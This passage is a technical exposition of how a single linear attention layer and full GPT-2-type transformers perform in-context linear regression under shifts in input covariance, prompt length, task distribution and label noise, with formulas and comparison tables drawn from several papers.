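The extra term is zero when M = N and small when the two lengths are close, so the layer's error matches that of ridge up to a constant factor. Wu and colleagues describe the layer as Bayes-optimal in this case, but the theorem is weaker than that, because a constant factor can matter. In the example with H = I and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the layer's error is 22% above that of ridge at N = M = 40 and nearly twice as high at N = M = 400 (0.093 against 0.050). As prompts get longer, both errors go to zero, but the ratio of the layer's error to that of ridge approaches 1 plus the signal-to-noise ratio.

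The proof needs the assumption about noise because it replaces tr(H) + σ²/ψ² with σ²/ψ², which changes the sum by at most a constant factor only if the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the noiseless prompts that Garg and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used.

### Shorter and longer test prompts

G depends on the length of the training prompts, so a change of length is itself a shift that the layer has to cope with. Let gᵢ be the eigenvalues of G. Repeating the derivation of the loss with test prompts of length M gives an error above the label noise of

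$$\psi^2\sum_i \lambda_i\left[(1-g_i\lambda_i)^2 + \frac{g_i^2\lambda_i\left(\mathrm{tr}(H)+\sigma^2/\psi^2+\lambda_i\right)}{M}\right]$$

The squared term is the error from shrinking the estimate, and it stays the same however long the test prompt is. The other term comes from fluctuations in the average of the yᵢxᵢ and grows as prompts get shorter. For H = I, d = 20 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a layer trained at N = 40 has these normalised errors:

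| Test length M | Layer trained at N = 40 | Layer trained at N = M | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.256 | 0.804 | 0.781 |
| 20 | 0.756 | 0.672 | 0.618 |
| 40 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.414 |
| 80 | 0.381 | 0.339 | 0.236 |
| 400 | 0.281 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Unlimited | 0.256 | 0 | 0 |

With ten examples, the layer does worse than always predicting zero. Even with unlimited examples, its error is a quarter of what always predicting zero gives, and all of that error comes from the shrinkage.

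Zhang and colleagues' definition of in-context learning allows for this remaining error. A model learns a class of functions "up to error η" if, on long enough prompts, its expected error falls below η or gets arbitrarily close to it. For noiseless labels and the same H, d and N, the layer has a normalised η of (21/61)² ≈ 0.12. η approaches zero as the training prompts get longer.

How much short test prompts increase the error depends on how the input variance is distributed across directions. In Corollary 5.4, Wu and colleagues take σ², ψ² and tr(H) all close to 1 and M smaller than N by at least a constant factor, and compare three kinds of spectrum. They state the error in excess of the label noise, up to constant factors.

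| Variances λᵢ | Ridge | Layer | Layer ÷ ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 1/s in s directions, with M < s < N | 1 | s/M | s/M |
| Polynomial: i⁻ᵃ, with a > 1 | M^{1/a}/M | N^{1/a}/M | (N/M)^{1/a} |
| Exponential: 2⁻ⁱ | log M / M | log N / M | log N / log M |

One calculation explains all three gaps. After training on prompts of length N, the layer multiplies by about 1/λᵢ in every direction whose variance λᵢ is above 1/N. On a prompt with only M examples, each of these directions adds about 1/M to the error. Ridge incurs this error only in directions with variance above 1/M and sets the weights for the others close to zero. So the layer does worst relative to ridge when many directions have variances between 1/N and 1/M.

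A fast-decaying spectrum has few such directions. For exponential decay with N = 10,000 and M = 100, the layer's error is about twice that of ridge. For polynomial decay with a = 2, N = 1,600 and M = 100, it is about four times that of ridge. These figures ignore the unspecified constants.

With a uniform spectrum, every direction can fall into the gap at once. For s = 500, N = 10,000 and M = 50, the layer's normalised error is about 16.5 by the exact formula, while ridge's is about 0.95 by the large-dimension formula. If the variance is spread over s < M directions, both methods can estimate every weight and the gap closes. It also closes for s > N²/M, where each direction has so little variance that the layer, like ridge, shrinks its estimate close to zero.

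Wu and colleagues trained a layer on prompts of N = 40 examples in 20 dimensions, with exponential and polynomial spectra, and tested it on prompts of M examples. The layer's error was close to that of ridge regression when M was near 40, and the gap grew when M was much smaller, as the theory predicts.

### How many training tasks does the layer need?

So far the layer has had the best possible G. A real training run has to find its d² entries from a finite number of tasks. Wu and colleagues study a run that sees T tasks once each, with N examples and a query per task. It starts at G = 0 and adjusts G directly by stochastic gradient descent, with a step size that begins at γ₀ and decays geometrically. If G_T is the matrix at the end, their Theorem 4.1 bounds its expected excess error by

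$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(G_T)\right]-L(G) \;\lesssim\; B_T + \left(\psi^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)+\sigma^2\right)\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{T_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{\log T}$$

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. B_T is the error that would remain if the same number of steps used the exact average loss, and it shrinks exponentially. The other term is the price of seeing a finite sample of tasks. It depends on the effective dimension

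$$D_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i,j} \min\{1,\, r_{ij}^2\}, \qquad r_{ij} = \gamma_0\,T_{\text{eff}}\,\lambda_i\,\tilde\lambda_j$$

where λ̃ⱼ is the variance of the average of the yᵢxᵢ along the j-th eigenvector of H. The double sum has one term for each entry of G. The gradient for entry (i, j) scales with the query's variance λᵢ and with λ̃ⱼ, so if both are small, the entry barely moves during training and adds almost nothing to the sum. An entry that training has had time to fit adds 1. The effective dimension therefore counts the entries that training has actually fitted, each of which picks up some sampling error.

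In the worst case, such as H = I with a large T, all d² entries count and the excess error falls as d²/T, up to logarithms. A layer with 100-dimensional inputs then needs well over 10,000 tasks. If the variances decay exponentially, the bound is instead

$$\frac{N^2+\log^2 T_{\text{eff}}}{T_{\text{eff}}}$$

which does not contain d at all. In their abstract, Wu and colleagues say that effective training needs "only" a small number of independent tasks. That is right for inputs whose variance lies mostly in a few directions, but not for H = I.

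The experiments support the favourable case. With d = 100, N = M = 200, σ = ψ = 1 and variances of 2⁻ⁱ, the layer's error moved towards that of ridge as the number of tasks rose from 10 to 100,000. The corollary behind the bound requires T_eff to be much larger than N³, which is 8 million here, so training seems to need fewer tasks than the proof requires. In another experiment, raising d from 10 to 100 hardly changed the error, but with variances of 2⁻ⁱ the 90 added directions hold less than a thousandth of the total variance, so they could hardly have affected it.

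Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer on 20-dimensional inputs, where coordinate i has variance i⁻⁴. Its error also approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. This test is fairly easy because the first coordinate has 92% of the input variance.

### Exact learning curves for H = I

Lu and colleagues replace these bounds with exact curves for the case H = I. They train a linear attention layer on a fixed set of n prompts until it fits them as well as it can, with or without a ridge penalty on its weights. Their layer has weights for the average of the yᵢ² in addition to G. Training and test prompts have the same length, which grows in proportion to d as d goes to infinity, while n grows in proportion to d². Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with d = 100 agree closely with the curves.

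When every prompt has its own task, n is larger than d² and there is no penalty, their formula reduces to

$$\text{test error} = \frac{n}{n-d^2}\left(\sigma^2 + \text{lowest possible error of the layer}\right)$$

where the test error includes the noise in the query's label. For prompts with N = M = 2d and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the lowest possible normalised error is 0.5. Subtracting the label noise again gives the error that remains after training:

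| Training prompts n | For d = 20 | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 2d² | 800 | 2.0 |
| 11d² | 4,400 | 0.65 |
| 101d² | 40,400 | 0.515 |

For large n, the excess falls as d²/n, matching the worst-case rate from Wu and colleagues. The layer is still worse than always predicting zero when there are only twice as many prompts as entries in G.

With fewer than d² training prompts, the layer can fit every label exactly, and adding prompts can increase its test error. For very long prompts and a noise variance of 1% of the signal, the test error is 0.2 at n = 0.9d² prompts, 1.01 at n = 0.99d², and 0.02 at n = 2d². It diverges at n = d², where the layer has just enough free entries to fit all the labels, including their noise, and needs extremely large values to do so. Statisticians call this kind of curve double descent. A ridge penalty on the weights lowers the peak. Lu and colleagues do not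 expect a peak when each training step uses fresh data, as in the runs by Wu and colleagues.

Lu and colleagues found the same peak in all the larger models they tested, including one with softmax attention alone and others with two or three blocks of softmax attention and an MLP. Across d = 20, 40 and 80, the number of prompts at which the softmax models stopped fitting their training data perfectly grew as d to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, close to the predicted 2. The data requirements of one linear layer therefore seem to carry over to these models, at least roughly. These results don't show whether the models also store something like G, and Lu and colleagues say they would not expect the specific algorithm to transfer.

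Their theory also covers training sets in which only k distinct tasks occur, each in many prompts. In the limit of many long prompts, the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on the k training tasks shrinks in proportion to 1 − k/d and vanishes once k exceeds d. This fits the role of G, since fewer than d weight vectors leave some directions in which no training task has a component, and the layer receives no signal there. A predictor that memorises the training tasks and picks among them would need a number of tasks exponential in d to do well on new ones.

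With fewer than d training tasks, longer prompts can increase the error on new tasks. If n is also larger than kd and there is almost no penalty on the weights, this error grows without limit as training and test prompts get longer. In directions that no training task covers, the layer has only random fluctuations to fit, and these shrink as prompts lengthen. The corresponding entries of G become less reliable, which causes errors on new tasks that have a component in those directions.

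## Which changes in the data break a single layer, and which does it survive?

A trained layer of linear attention fails when the spread of the inputs changes, and longer prompts do not help. It handles new weight vectors, unusual queries and noisier labels much better, at least when prompts are long. All of this follows from the formula for G, because G is fixed after training, regardless of the test data.

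On a long test prompt whose inputs have covariance H′, the layer's estimate of w approaches GH′w. If the training prompts were long too, G is close to H⁻¹ and the estimate is close to

$$\hat w = H^{-1}H'w$$

This equals w if H′ = H. The figures below are for noiseless labels and long prompts in both training and test, unless a length or noise level is stated.

### Inputs on a different scale

Multiplying every test input by c gives H′ = c²H, so the estimate is c²w and every prediction is c² times the correct value. The normalised error is therefore (c² − 1)². Zhang and colleagues use this case in section 4.2 of their paper to show that the layer cannot tolerate covariate shift.

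If we double all the inputs in the earlier example, where H = diag(2, 0.5) and w = (3, −1), the average of the yᵢxᵢ approaches (24, −2), and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives (12, −4) as the estimate of w. The query (1, 2) becomes (2, 4), whose correct label is 6 − 4 = 2, but the layer predicts 24 − 16 = 8. Least squares still returns (3, −1), because XᵀX and Xᵀy both grow by a factor of 4.

A change of units causes the same error. If lengths are in metres in one prompt and centimetres in another, the labels stay the same and the correct weights are 100 times smaller in the second prompt, but the layer's predictions there are still 10,000 times too large.

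Shorter prompts change the size of the error but not the point at which the layer becomes useless. Divide the layer's loss by the variance of the noiseless label, and it has the form 1 − 2b + q, where b is linear in G and q is quadratic in G. At the best G, q equals b, so the normalised error on familiar data is e₀ = 1 − b. Scaling the inputs by c multiplies b by c² and q by c⁴. For M = N the error is therefore

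$$1-(1-e_0)\,c^2\,(2-c^2)$$

This equals 1 at c = √2 for any H and N. Once the inputs are more than about 41% too large, always predicting zero is better than using the layer.

| Input scale c | Long prompts | H = I, d = 20, N = M = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| √2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 64 | 42 |

The error has no upper limit when the inputs are too large, but it never exceeds 1 when they are too small, because the predictions are then too small as well.

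### The same total variance in other directions

Rescaling the whole prompt to match the training data's total variance would undo the previous shift, but would not help if the variance had moved from one direction to another.

Train on H = diag(2, 0.5) and test on H′ = diag(0.5, 2), which is the same distribution turned by 90 degrees. For w = (3, −1) the average of the yᵢxᵢ is now (1.5, −2), and the layer estimates w as (0.75, −4). For the query (1, 2) it predicts −7.25, where the correct answer is 1. When H and H′ have the same eigenvectors, with variances λᵢ and λᵢ′, the normalised error over all tasks and queries is

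$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i'\left(\lambda_i'/\lambda_i-1\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i'}$$

Here the error is (0.5 × 0.75² + 2 × 3²)/2.5 ≈ 7.3. Nearly all of it comes from the second coordinate, whose variance rose from 0.5 to 2. The error is smaller for smaller rotations, at 0.17 for 15 degrees, 0.88 for 30 degrees and 2.4 for 45 degrees.

A single layer does worst when the test inputs vary in a direction in which the training inputs hardly varied, because H⁻¹ is very large there. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) study training inputs with variance 1 + ε in each direction of an r-dimensional subspace and only ε outside it. They tilt the subspace at test time and find that the error grows as 1/ε². With ε = 0.01 and a tilt of 90 degrees, the normalised error is around 10,000.

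Short training prompts give some protection, because they make G smaller. In a direction with no variance at all in training, the formula gives G an eigenvalue of N/(tr(H) + σ²/ψ²), which grows with N. So the longer training prompts that improve the layer on familiar data also make it more fragile. For the swap of diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), with long test prompts, the normalised errors are:

| Training length N | Familiar inputs | Swapped variances |
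|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.3 |

Shifting the mean of the inputs can be even worse. If the inputs have mean m, the average of the yᵢxᵢ approaches (H′ + mmᵀ)w, so the shift has the same effect on the layer as a large extra variance along m. Least squares is again unaffected, but with H = I and d = 20, the layer's normalised error is 6 when 0.5 is added to every coordinate of every input, and 210 when 1 is added.

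The shape of the input distribution matters much less. On long prompts, the inputs affect the estimate only through their second moments, which are the averages of the products of their coordinates. Replacing Gaussian inputs with uniform ones that have the same mean and covariance therefore leaves the prediction unchanged in the limit of long prompts.

It is natural to ask whether the missing softmax causes these failures. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares the training of a softmax layer on this regression problem with that of a linear attention layer on infinitely long prompts. For Gaussian inputs, a short calculation shows how close the two are. Let B be the matrix in the softmax layer's matching scores, so that example i gets a weight proportional to exp(xᵢᵀBx_q). Reweighting a Gaussian in this way moves its mean to H′Bx_q and changes nothing else.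 The weighted average of the labels then approaches

$$w^\top H' B\, x_q$$

which is the linear layer's prediction with Bᵀ in place of G. A single softmax layer that has learned B = H⁻¹ is therefore also wrong by a factor of c² when the inputs are scaled, provided the prompt is long enough for the limit to apply. Naim and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that none of the five alternatives to standard softmax attention they tried, linear attention among them, made a trained model indifferent to scale.

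### New weight vectors

The layer's output is linear in the labels, so if every w is twice as long as in training and the labels have no noise, the labels and the prediction both double and the normalised error stays the same for any prompt length. On long prompts the direction of w doesn't matter either, since H⁻¹Hw = w for every w.

The labels need not be linear in the inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that, for whatever relation the prompt contains, the layer's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most order 1/M + 1/N², as long as the inputs still come from N(0, H). The constants in this bound depend on the relation and on H. For example, if the inputs are one-dimensional with variance 1 and the labels are y = x³, the best line through the origin is 3x, and on long prompts the layer predicts 3x_q.

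These results have a limit, because Zhang and colleagues assume that training tasks vary equally in every direction. Otherwise the formula for G contains A⁻¹, the inverse of the tasks' second-moment matrix, and the layer shrinks its estimate most in directions where training tasks varied least. Kwon and colleagues work out the extreme case. They draw training tasks from an r-dimensional subspace, with H = I, and test on tasks from a subspace tilted by an angle θ. As prompts grow, the error above the label noise approaches

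$$r\sin^2\theta$$

The label's variance is r, so the normalised error is sin²θ, which is 0.25 at 30 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. This error arises because G has become a projection onto the training subspace, so the layer discards the part of w outside it. At worst, the layer does as badly as always predicting zero, whereas the error had no upper bound when the same tilt was applied to the inputs.

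The result also depends on the order in which Kwon and colleagues take their limits. They first let the variance ε of the tasks outside the subspace go to zero, then let the number of examples per training prompt, N, grow. For a fixed ε, the layer keeps a fraction of roughly 1/(1 + r/(Nε)) of the part of w outside the subspace, and this fraction rises to 1 as N grows. With r = 5 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the values in their experiments, the layer keeps about 0.04% at N = 200 and half at N of about 500,000.

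Less extreme mismatches also matter at ordinary prompt lengths. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive an exact high-dimensional formula for the layer's error when the covariance of the weight vectors differs between training and test. They illustrate it with training tasks whose variance falls evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest, prompts twice as long as the dimension, and label noise at 1% of the signal. With unlimited training data, the formula for G gives these normalised errors for that case:

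| Test tasks | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| Distributed as in training | 0.30 |
| All along the strongest training direction | 0.24 |
| All along the weakest training direction | 1.14 |

A task shift can raise or lower the error, depending on where the new tasks lie. When they lie in the weak direction, the layer shrinks its estimate almost to zero but still picks up random fluctuations from all the other directions, so it does worse than predicting zero. Longer training prompts reduce the gap because the term containing A⁻¹ is divided by N.

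### Unusual queries

When the prompt is long and its example inputs come from the training distribution, the layer estimates w accurately from the examples alone, so the query can come from any distribution. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but add that it may not hold when the prompt is short and the query depends on the examples.

If the query is at right angles to every input in the prompt and G is a multiple of the identity, the layer predicts zero. Ridge regression also predicts zero, and no predictor could do better on average, because the examples contain no information about w in that direction. A query that repeats one of the examples is a fairer test because, without noise, the prompt already contains the correct label. Least squares returns that label exactly, but the layer with H = I, d = 20 and N = M = 40 has a normalised error of 0.23, compared with 0.34 for a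 fresh query.

Short training prompts also make some queries harder than others. After training on noiseless prompts of ten examples with H = diag(2, 0.5), the layer shrinks the second weight more than the first. Even with a very long test prompt, the normalised error is 0.14 for queries along the second coordinate, compared with 0.055 for ordinary queries.

A single layer can fail when the distribution of the examples changes. Suppose we make all the examples' coordinates positive by taking the absolute values of standard Gaussian inputs, but draw the query from an ordinary Gaussian. The examples no longer have mean zero, so their second moments differ from those in training. As a result, a layer with G = I and d = 20 has a normalised error of about 7.7 on long prompts. The change in the examples causes this error, although the setup looks like a query shift because only the query can have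 negative coordinates.

### Noisier labels

Noisier test labels make the average of the yᵢxᵢ fluctuate more, but they do not bias the estimate of w. These fluctuations shrink as the prompt gets longer. On short prompts, the layer predicts less accurately because training fitted G to a different noise level.

Take H = I, d = 20, N = M = 40 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 in training. The formula by Wu and colleagues gives G = gI with g = 1/2.025 ≈ 0.494. If the test noise variance is k times the training value, the normalised error is

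$$(1-g)^2+g^2\,\frac{21+20k}{40}$$

| Test noise variance | Layer as trained | Layer retrained for this noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| As in training | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 times | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 10 times | 1.60 | 0.85 |

The layer does worse than always predicting zero once the noise variance reaches about five times its training value. Less noise than in training does little harm.

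Changing the length of w is harmless when the labels have no noise. With noisy labels, it has the same effect as changing the noise, because only the ratio between the two matters. Halving every weight while the noise stays the same is equivalent to k = 4, so the error rises to 0.87. Doubling the weights lowers it to 0.41.

As M grows, the error falls to (1 − g)² ≈ 0.26 at any level of test noise. This is the same shrinkage error as on familiar data, and training on prompts of 400 examples instead of 40 reduces it to about 0.009.

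### A wrong prior fades but a wrong covariance does not

The ridge penalty σ²/ψ² also comes from training. It encodes a prior, an assumption about the noise and the tasks that does not depend on the examples. The next table compares the same layer, at ten times the training noise, with ridge regression whose penalty is ten times too small. The ridge figures come from extending Lu and colleagues' large-dimension formula to a wrongly tuned penalty.

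| Test length M | Layer as trained | Ridge, training penalty | Ridge, correct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.60 | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 4,000 | 0.27 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Unlimited | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

At 40 examples, the wrongly tuned ridge regression does worse than the layer. Its penalty is so small that it fits much of the noise, whereas the layer shrinks its estimates more strongly. By 4,000 examples, the wrong penalty hardly matters, and the layer has stopped improving.

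The logarithm of the posterior density of w has one term for each example but only one for the prior, so the prior's share of the total shrinks as examples accumulate, which statisticians call the washing out of the prior. An error in G does not shrink as examples are added, because G multiplies the layer's whole summary of them.

Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, w = 3, and the input variance is 1 in training and 4 at test. Ridge regression with a badly chosen penalty of 5 estimates w as about 2.67 from a typical prompt of ten noiseless examples, and as 2.996 from a thousand. A single layer trained on long prompts estimates 12 on average at either prompt length.

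A Bayesian predictor can also treat the noise level as unknown and learn it from the prompt. The Bayes-optimal predictor in the experiment by Liu and colleagues did this to correct its prior, which was near 1, when the true noise levels were about 0.5, 2 and 4. It needs no correction when the input covariance changes, because it does not use H.

Without noise, scaling the weight vectors does not harm a single layer, and a change in noise does lasting harm only to the extent that the prompts stay short. The stored covariance therefore does not make the model fail under every change of scale or noise. The passage in which Liu and colleagues introduce statistical shortcuts could be read to imply that it does, because it mentions scaling the weight vectors and changing the signal-to-noise ratio as examples of simple task shifts. The failure that Zhang and colleagues prove comes from a change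 in the inputs. Wu and colleagues, whom the passage also cites, change only the length of the prompts between training and test.

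## Do full transformers fail in the same way?

Full transformers, with softmax attention and many layers, also lose accuracy when the scale of their inputs changes. But their errors are mostly far smaller than a single layer's, and some changes of covariance that would ruin a single layer's predictions barely affect them, so they can't simply be multiplying by a stored H⁻¹. It is harder to tell what they do store, because other parts of a full transformer, such as normalisation layers and positional encodings, can separately cause errors on unfamiliar data.

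### Scaled weights and scaled inputs

Garg and colleagues ran the most direct test on their 12-layer GPT-2-type model, which they had trained on noiseless 20-dimensional problems with H = I. Without retraining it, they multiplied either the problems' weight vectors or the inputs by a factor c of 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3, and measured the error with 40 examples in the prompt.

The published errors are probably c² times the normalised error, so we need to divide them by c² before comparing them with the theory. Tripling the weights or the inputs triples the labels, which multiplies the squared error of always predicting zero by nine. But the code released for these experiments, *in context learning* (Tsipras and Garg, 2022), prepares results for plotting by dividing each squared error by d = 20, the variance of the labels in training, whatever the value of c. The last column of the table gives the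 exact normalised error of one linear attention layer, trained and tested on prompts of 40 noiseless examples.

| Change | Published error | Divided by c² | Single linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.34 |
| Weights × 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.011 | 0.34 |
| Weights × 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 | 0.34 |
| Weights × 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.34 |
| Weights × 3 | 0.0278 | 0.0031 | 0.34 |
| Inputs × 1/3 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.86 |
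| Inputs × 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Inputs × 2 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 6.2 |
| Inputs × 3 | 0.58 | 0.064 | 42 |

The transformer must be getting most of its information about the scale of the inputs from the prompt, because on large inputs it does not behave like a layer with a stored H⁻¹. When the inputs are tripled, the stored matrix would make every prediction on a long prompt nine times too large. The transformer's normalised error on tripled inputs is 0.064. If its predictions were on average k times the correct values, this error would be at least (k − 1)², so k must be between 0.75 and 1.25. Even if the published 0.58 were already normalised, k could not exceed 1.76.

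The transformer's error still depends on the scale of the training inputs. Multiplying either the weights or the inputs by c scales the labels by the same factor, so the weight tests are a control for the input tests. Scaling the inputs gave an error 21 times as high as scaling the weights at c = 3, 27 times at c = 2, 16 times at c = 1/2 and 250 times at c = 1/3. These ratios do not depend on how the errors are normalised.

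The transformer's results are strangest when the inputs are too small, because they contradict the single-layer theory whether or not the error needs correcting. At c = 1/3 the transformer's corrected error is 2.7, much worse than always predicting zero, whereas a single layer's error never exceeds 1 on inputs that are too small. If no correction is needed, the transformer's error is 0.30, well below the single layer's 0.86.

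### Other changes of covariance

Garg and colleagues also changed the covariance while keeping the expected squared length of the inputs at its training value. In one test, all the inputs in a prompt came from a random 10-dimensional subspace, so the variance doubled in ten directions and fell to zero in the other ten. The single layer above has a normalised error of 0.57 under this shift. The transformer's error was 0.00057 with 40 examples, about the same as on prompts from the training distribution.

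Gradually increasing the input dimension during training does not seem to explain this result. To speed up learning, Garg and colleagues began with inputs whose coordinates were all zero except the first five, and added one coordinate every 2,000 steps, so the model trained on lower-dimensional inputs for the first 30,000 of its 500,000 steps. When they trained a 20-dimensional model without this curriculum, they found no qualitative difference in most tests, with or without a shift.

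Restricting the examples to a single orthant, where each coordinate keeps the same sign throughout the prompt, raised the transformer's error slightly more. With 40 examples the error rose to 0.004, while a single layer's would be 3.6.

The model had more trouble with a skewed covariance, where the variance of the i-th direction was proportional to 1/i². After rescaling, the variances range from 12.5 to 0.03, and a single layer trained on H = I would have an error of about 36. The transformer matched least squares up to about ten examples and then stopped improving. Its error was mostly less than half that of averaging the labels of the three examples nearest the query. Even if those labels were unrelated to the query, averaging them would give an error of only 1.33, so the transformer's error was mostly below 0.67.

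The ten strongest directions hold 97% of the variance, so the error that remained when the model stopped improving probably comes from the weak directions, where least squares has to divide by variances up to 400 times smaller than the largest. A model that computed everything from the prompt, but with limited precision or a limited number of correction steps, would also stop improving there. A stored H⁻¹ would cause most of its error in the strongest direction, where the variance rose more than twelvefold.

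Tests with noisy labels give separate evidence that the transformer computes something like (XᵀX)⁻¹. Garg and colleagues added noise of variance 1 to the examples' labels, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20. The transformer's error closely followed that of least squares except near 20 examples, where both errors peaked. Least squares has this peak because XᵀX is often close to singular when there are as many examples as dimensions, and inverting it greatly amplifies the noise. The error of a layer with a fixed G instead falls steadily as examples are added.

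The peak also shows that the model did learn one statistic from training, the noise level. Ridge regression with the correct penalty would avoid the peak, with an error of about 0.2 at 20 examples by the large-dimension formula. But the model was trained only on noiseless labels, for which the correct penalty is zero. It therefore behaves like a predictor set for the wrong noise level, a mistake that matters less as the prompt grows.

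### Normalisation layers

One possible reason the scale of the inputs matters to a model that mostly computes the covariance from the prompt is layer normalisation, which the single-layer theory leaves out. In a GPT-2-type transformer, each attention layer and each MLP first subtracts the mean of the entries from the vector at each position, rescales the vector to a fixed length, and applies learned gains and offsets. Unnormalised vectors also pass around these layers, but no layer takes them as input in that form.

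Without anything else in the vector, this would erase the length of an input altogether. In the code by Tsipras and Garg, a linear map with a constant offset turns each input into a 256-dimensional vector, and the GPT-2 model adds a positional encoding, a learned vector that marks the position in the sequence. Some information about the length survives because these additions do not scale with the input. Suppose that they have length 1, that the input contributes a component of length r at right angles to them, and that normalisation scales the total to length 1. The input's share is then

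$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

which is 0.32 for r = 1/3, 0.71 for r = 1, 0.95 for r = 3 and 0.99 for r = 9. Going from 3 to 9 hardly changes what the next layer receives. At the other end, a small input leaves a vector that consists mostly of the offset and the encoding. Later layers can learn to undo this compression over the range of lengths that occur in training, but nothing teaches them to do so outside it.

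Layer normalisation could make a transformer sensitive to the scale of its inputs even if the transformer stored no covariance. This would also fit the model's poor result on inputs scaled to a third of their usual size. But Garg and colleagues did not retrain their model without layer normalisation, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

Normalisation does impose one definite limit, on the size of the model's predictions. GPT-2 also normalises its final vector, and its prediction is a linear function of the result, so the prediction has a maximum size that depends only on the model's weights. Least squares predictions have no maximum, so no transformer of this type can match least squares at every scale. This limit does not explain the errors on tripled inputs, because tripling the regression weights produced labels just as large with an error of only 0.003.

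Differences between separately trained models are also evidence against a single stored matrix as the cause. For one layer of linear attention, the loss has only one best G, so every successful training run should fail on scaled inputs by the same amount. Garg and colleagues trained three models with different random seeds at each of several dimensions. The errors on scaled inputs varied widely between seeds, even with 10-dimensional inputs. They also showed no clear trend with model size across models of 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters, although larger models generally did better on the skewed covariance and orthant tests. A model's behavior on scaled inputs therefore seems to depend partly on random variation in training.

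### Higher variances

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 models of the same size, again trained on 20-dimensional noiseless problems with H = I. They trained separate models on prompts of N = 40, 70 and 100 examples. For each test covariance, they drew 20 variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and multiplied them all by 1, 4 or 9. They averaged each error over 64 such covariances, with 64 prompts per covariance.

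The models succeeded when the multiplier was 1 and failed when it was 4 or 9. (Training on varied covariances helped at high variances, but those models still fell short of least squares at 9.) A single layer trained on H = I would already fail at a multiplier of 1. If s is the multiplier, its normalised error on long prompts is

$$6s^2 - 4s + 1$$

which is 3, 81 and 451 for the three tests. So the full transformers again tolerate a shift that a single layer cannot.

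The failure at 4 may be compatible with the result of Garg and colleagues, whose model had an error of only about 0.01 when every input was doubled, which also multiplies the variances by 4. Doubling the inputs makes every coordinate spread twice as widely, whereas exponential draws can make one coordinate spread much more widely than that. The largest of 20 exponential draws with mean 1 is about 3.6 on average, so with a multiplier of 4 the largest variance is around 14, and that coordinate typically spreads 3.8 times as widely as in training. The spread is 5.7 times as wide with a multiplier of 9, but only 1.9 times with a multiplier of 1. The two sets of results agree if models start to fail when some coordinate goes beyond roughly three times its usual range.

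This pattern suggests that the model becomes unreliable outside a range of familiar inputs. A layer that stores H⁻¹ has no such range, because its error grows as soon as the covariance differs from H. But Zhang and colleagues report only the final errors, so their test cannot determine whether those errors come from compressed inputs or from other effects of large values.

### Prompts longer than those in training

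When Zhang and colleagues gave their GPT-2 models more examples than any training prompt had contained, the error rose sharply, whether training and test used fixed or varied covariances. By contrast, a single linear layer's error keeps falling as the test prompt grows.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the positional encodings cause the jump. GPT-2 has a separate encoding for each position. Each starts out random, and training adjusts it only if some training prompt reaches its position. Each example takes up two positions, one for the input and one for the label. Zhang and colleagues started from code by Tsipras and Garg, in which the model has 202 encodings but linear-regression training prompts never go beyond position 82. A prompt with 60 examples would therefore contain about 40 positions whose encodings still have their random starting values.

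A transformer has to connect each label to the input just before it, and the two-layer model of von Oswald and colleagues appeared to do this in its first layer. If a transformer uses positional encodings to find the matching input, random encodings could lead it to pair labels with the wrong inputs. Extra examples would then add wrong equations to the regression problem.

The natural test is to remove the encodings. Zhang and colleagues cite Ahuja, Panwar and Goyal, who did this with GPT-2 models and found that performance on longer prompts improved, which supports the conjecture. The model doesn't need the encodings for this task, because the order of the examples doesn't affect the correct answer.

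The jump was smaller when the test inputs had higher variance, which Zhang and colleagues could not explain. Layer normalisation may be the reason. A larger input makes up more of the normalised vector and the encoding makes up less, so a random encoding does less harm.

This failure comes from weights that training never adjusted, not from the input covariance, and it occurs even when the test inputs have the same distribution as in training. Any comparison of full transformers on shifted inputs should therefore keep the prompts within the training length, as Garg and colleagues did with their 40 examples.

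### Unfamiliar noise levels

Liu and colleagues changed the noise instead of the inputs. They trained transformers at a typical noise level of 1 and tested them at 0.5, 2 and 4. At these new levels, the transformers' predictions departed from those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which corrected its mistaken prior as it received more examples.

Suppose the predictor's prior counts for as much as ten measurements that put the noise variance at 1, while the true variance is 4. After ten informative measurements its estimate is

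$$\frac{10\cdot 1 + 10\cdot 4}{20} = 2.5$$

and after 90 it is 3.7. A transformer that stored a prior in this way, and combined it properly with the prompt, would correct itself at the same pace. So a stored prior by itself does not explain why the models departed from this predictor.

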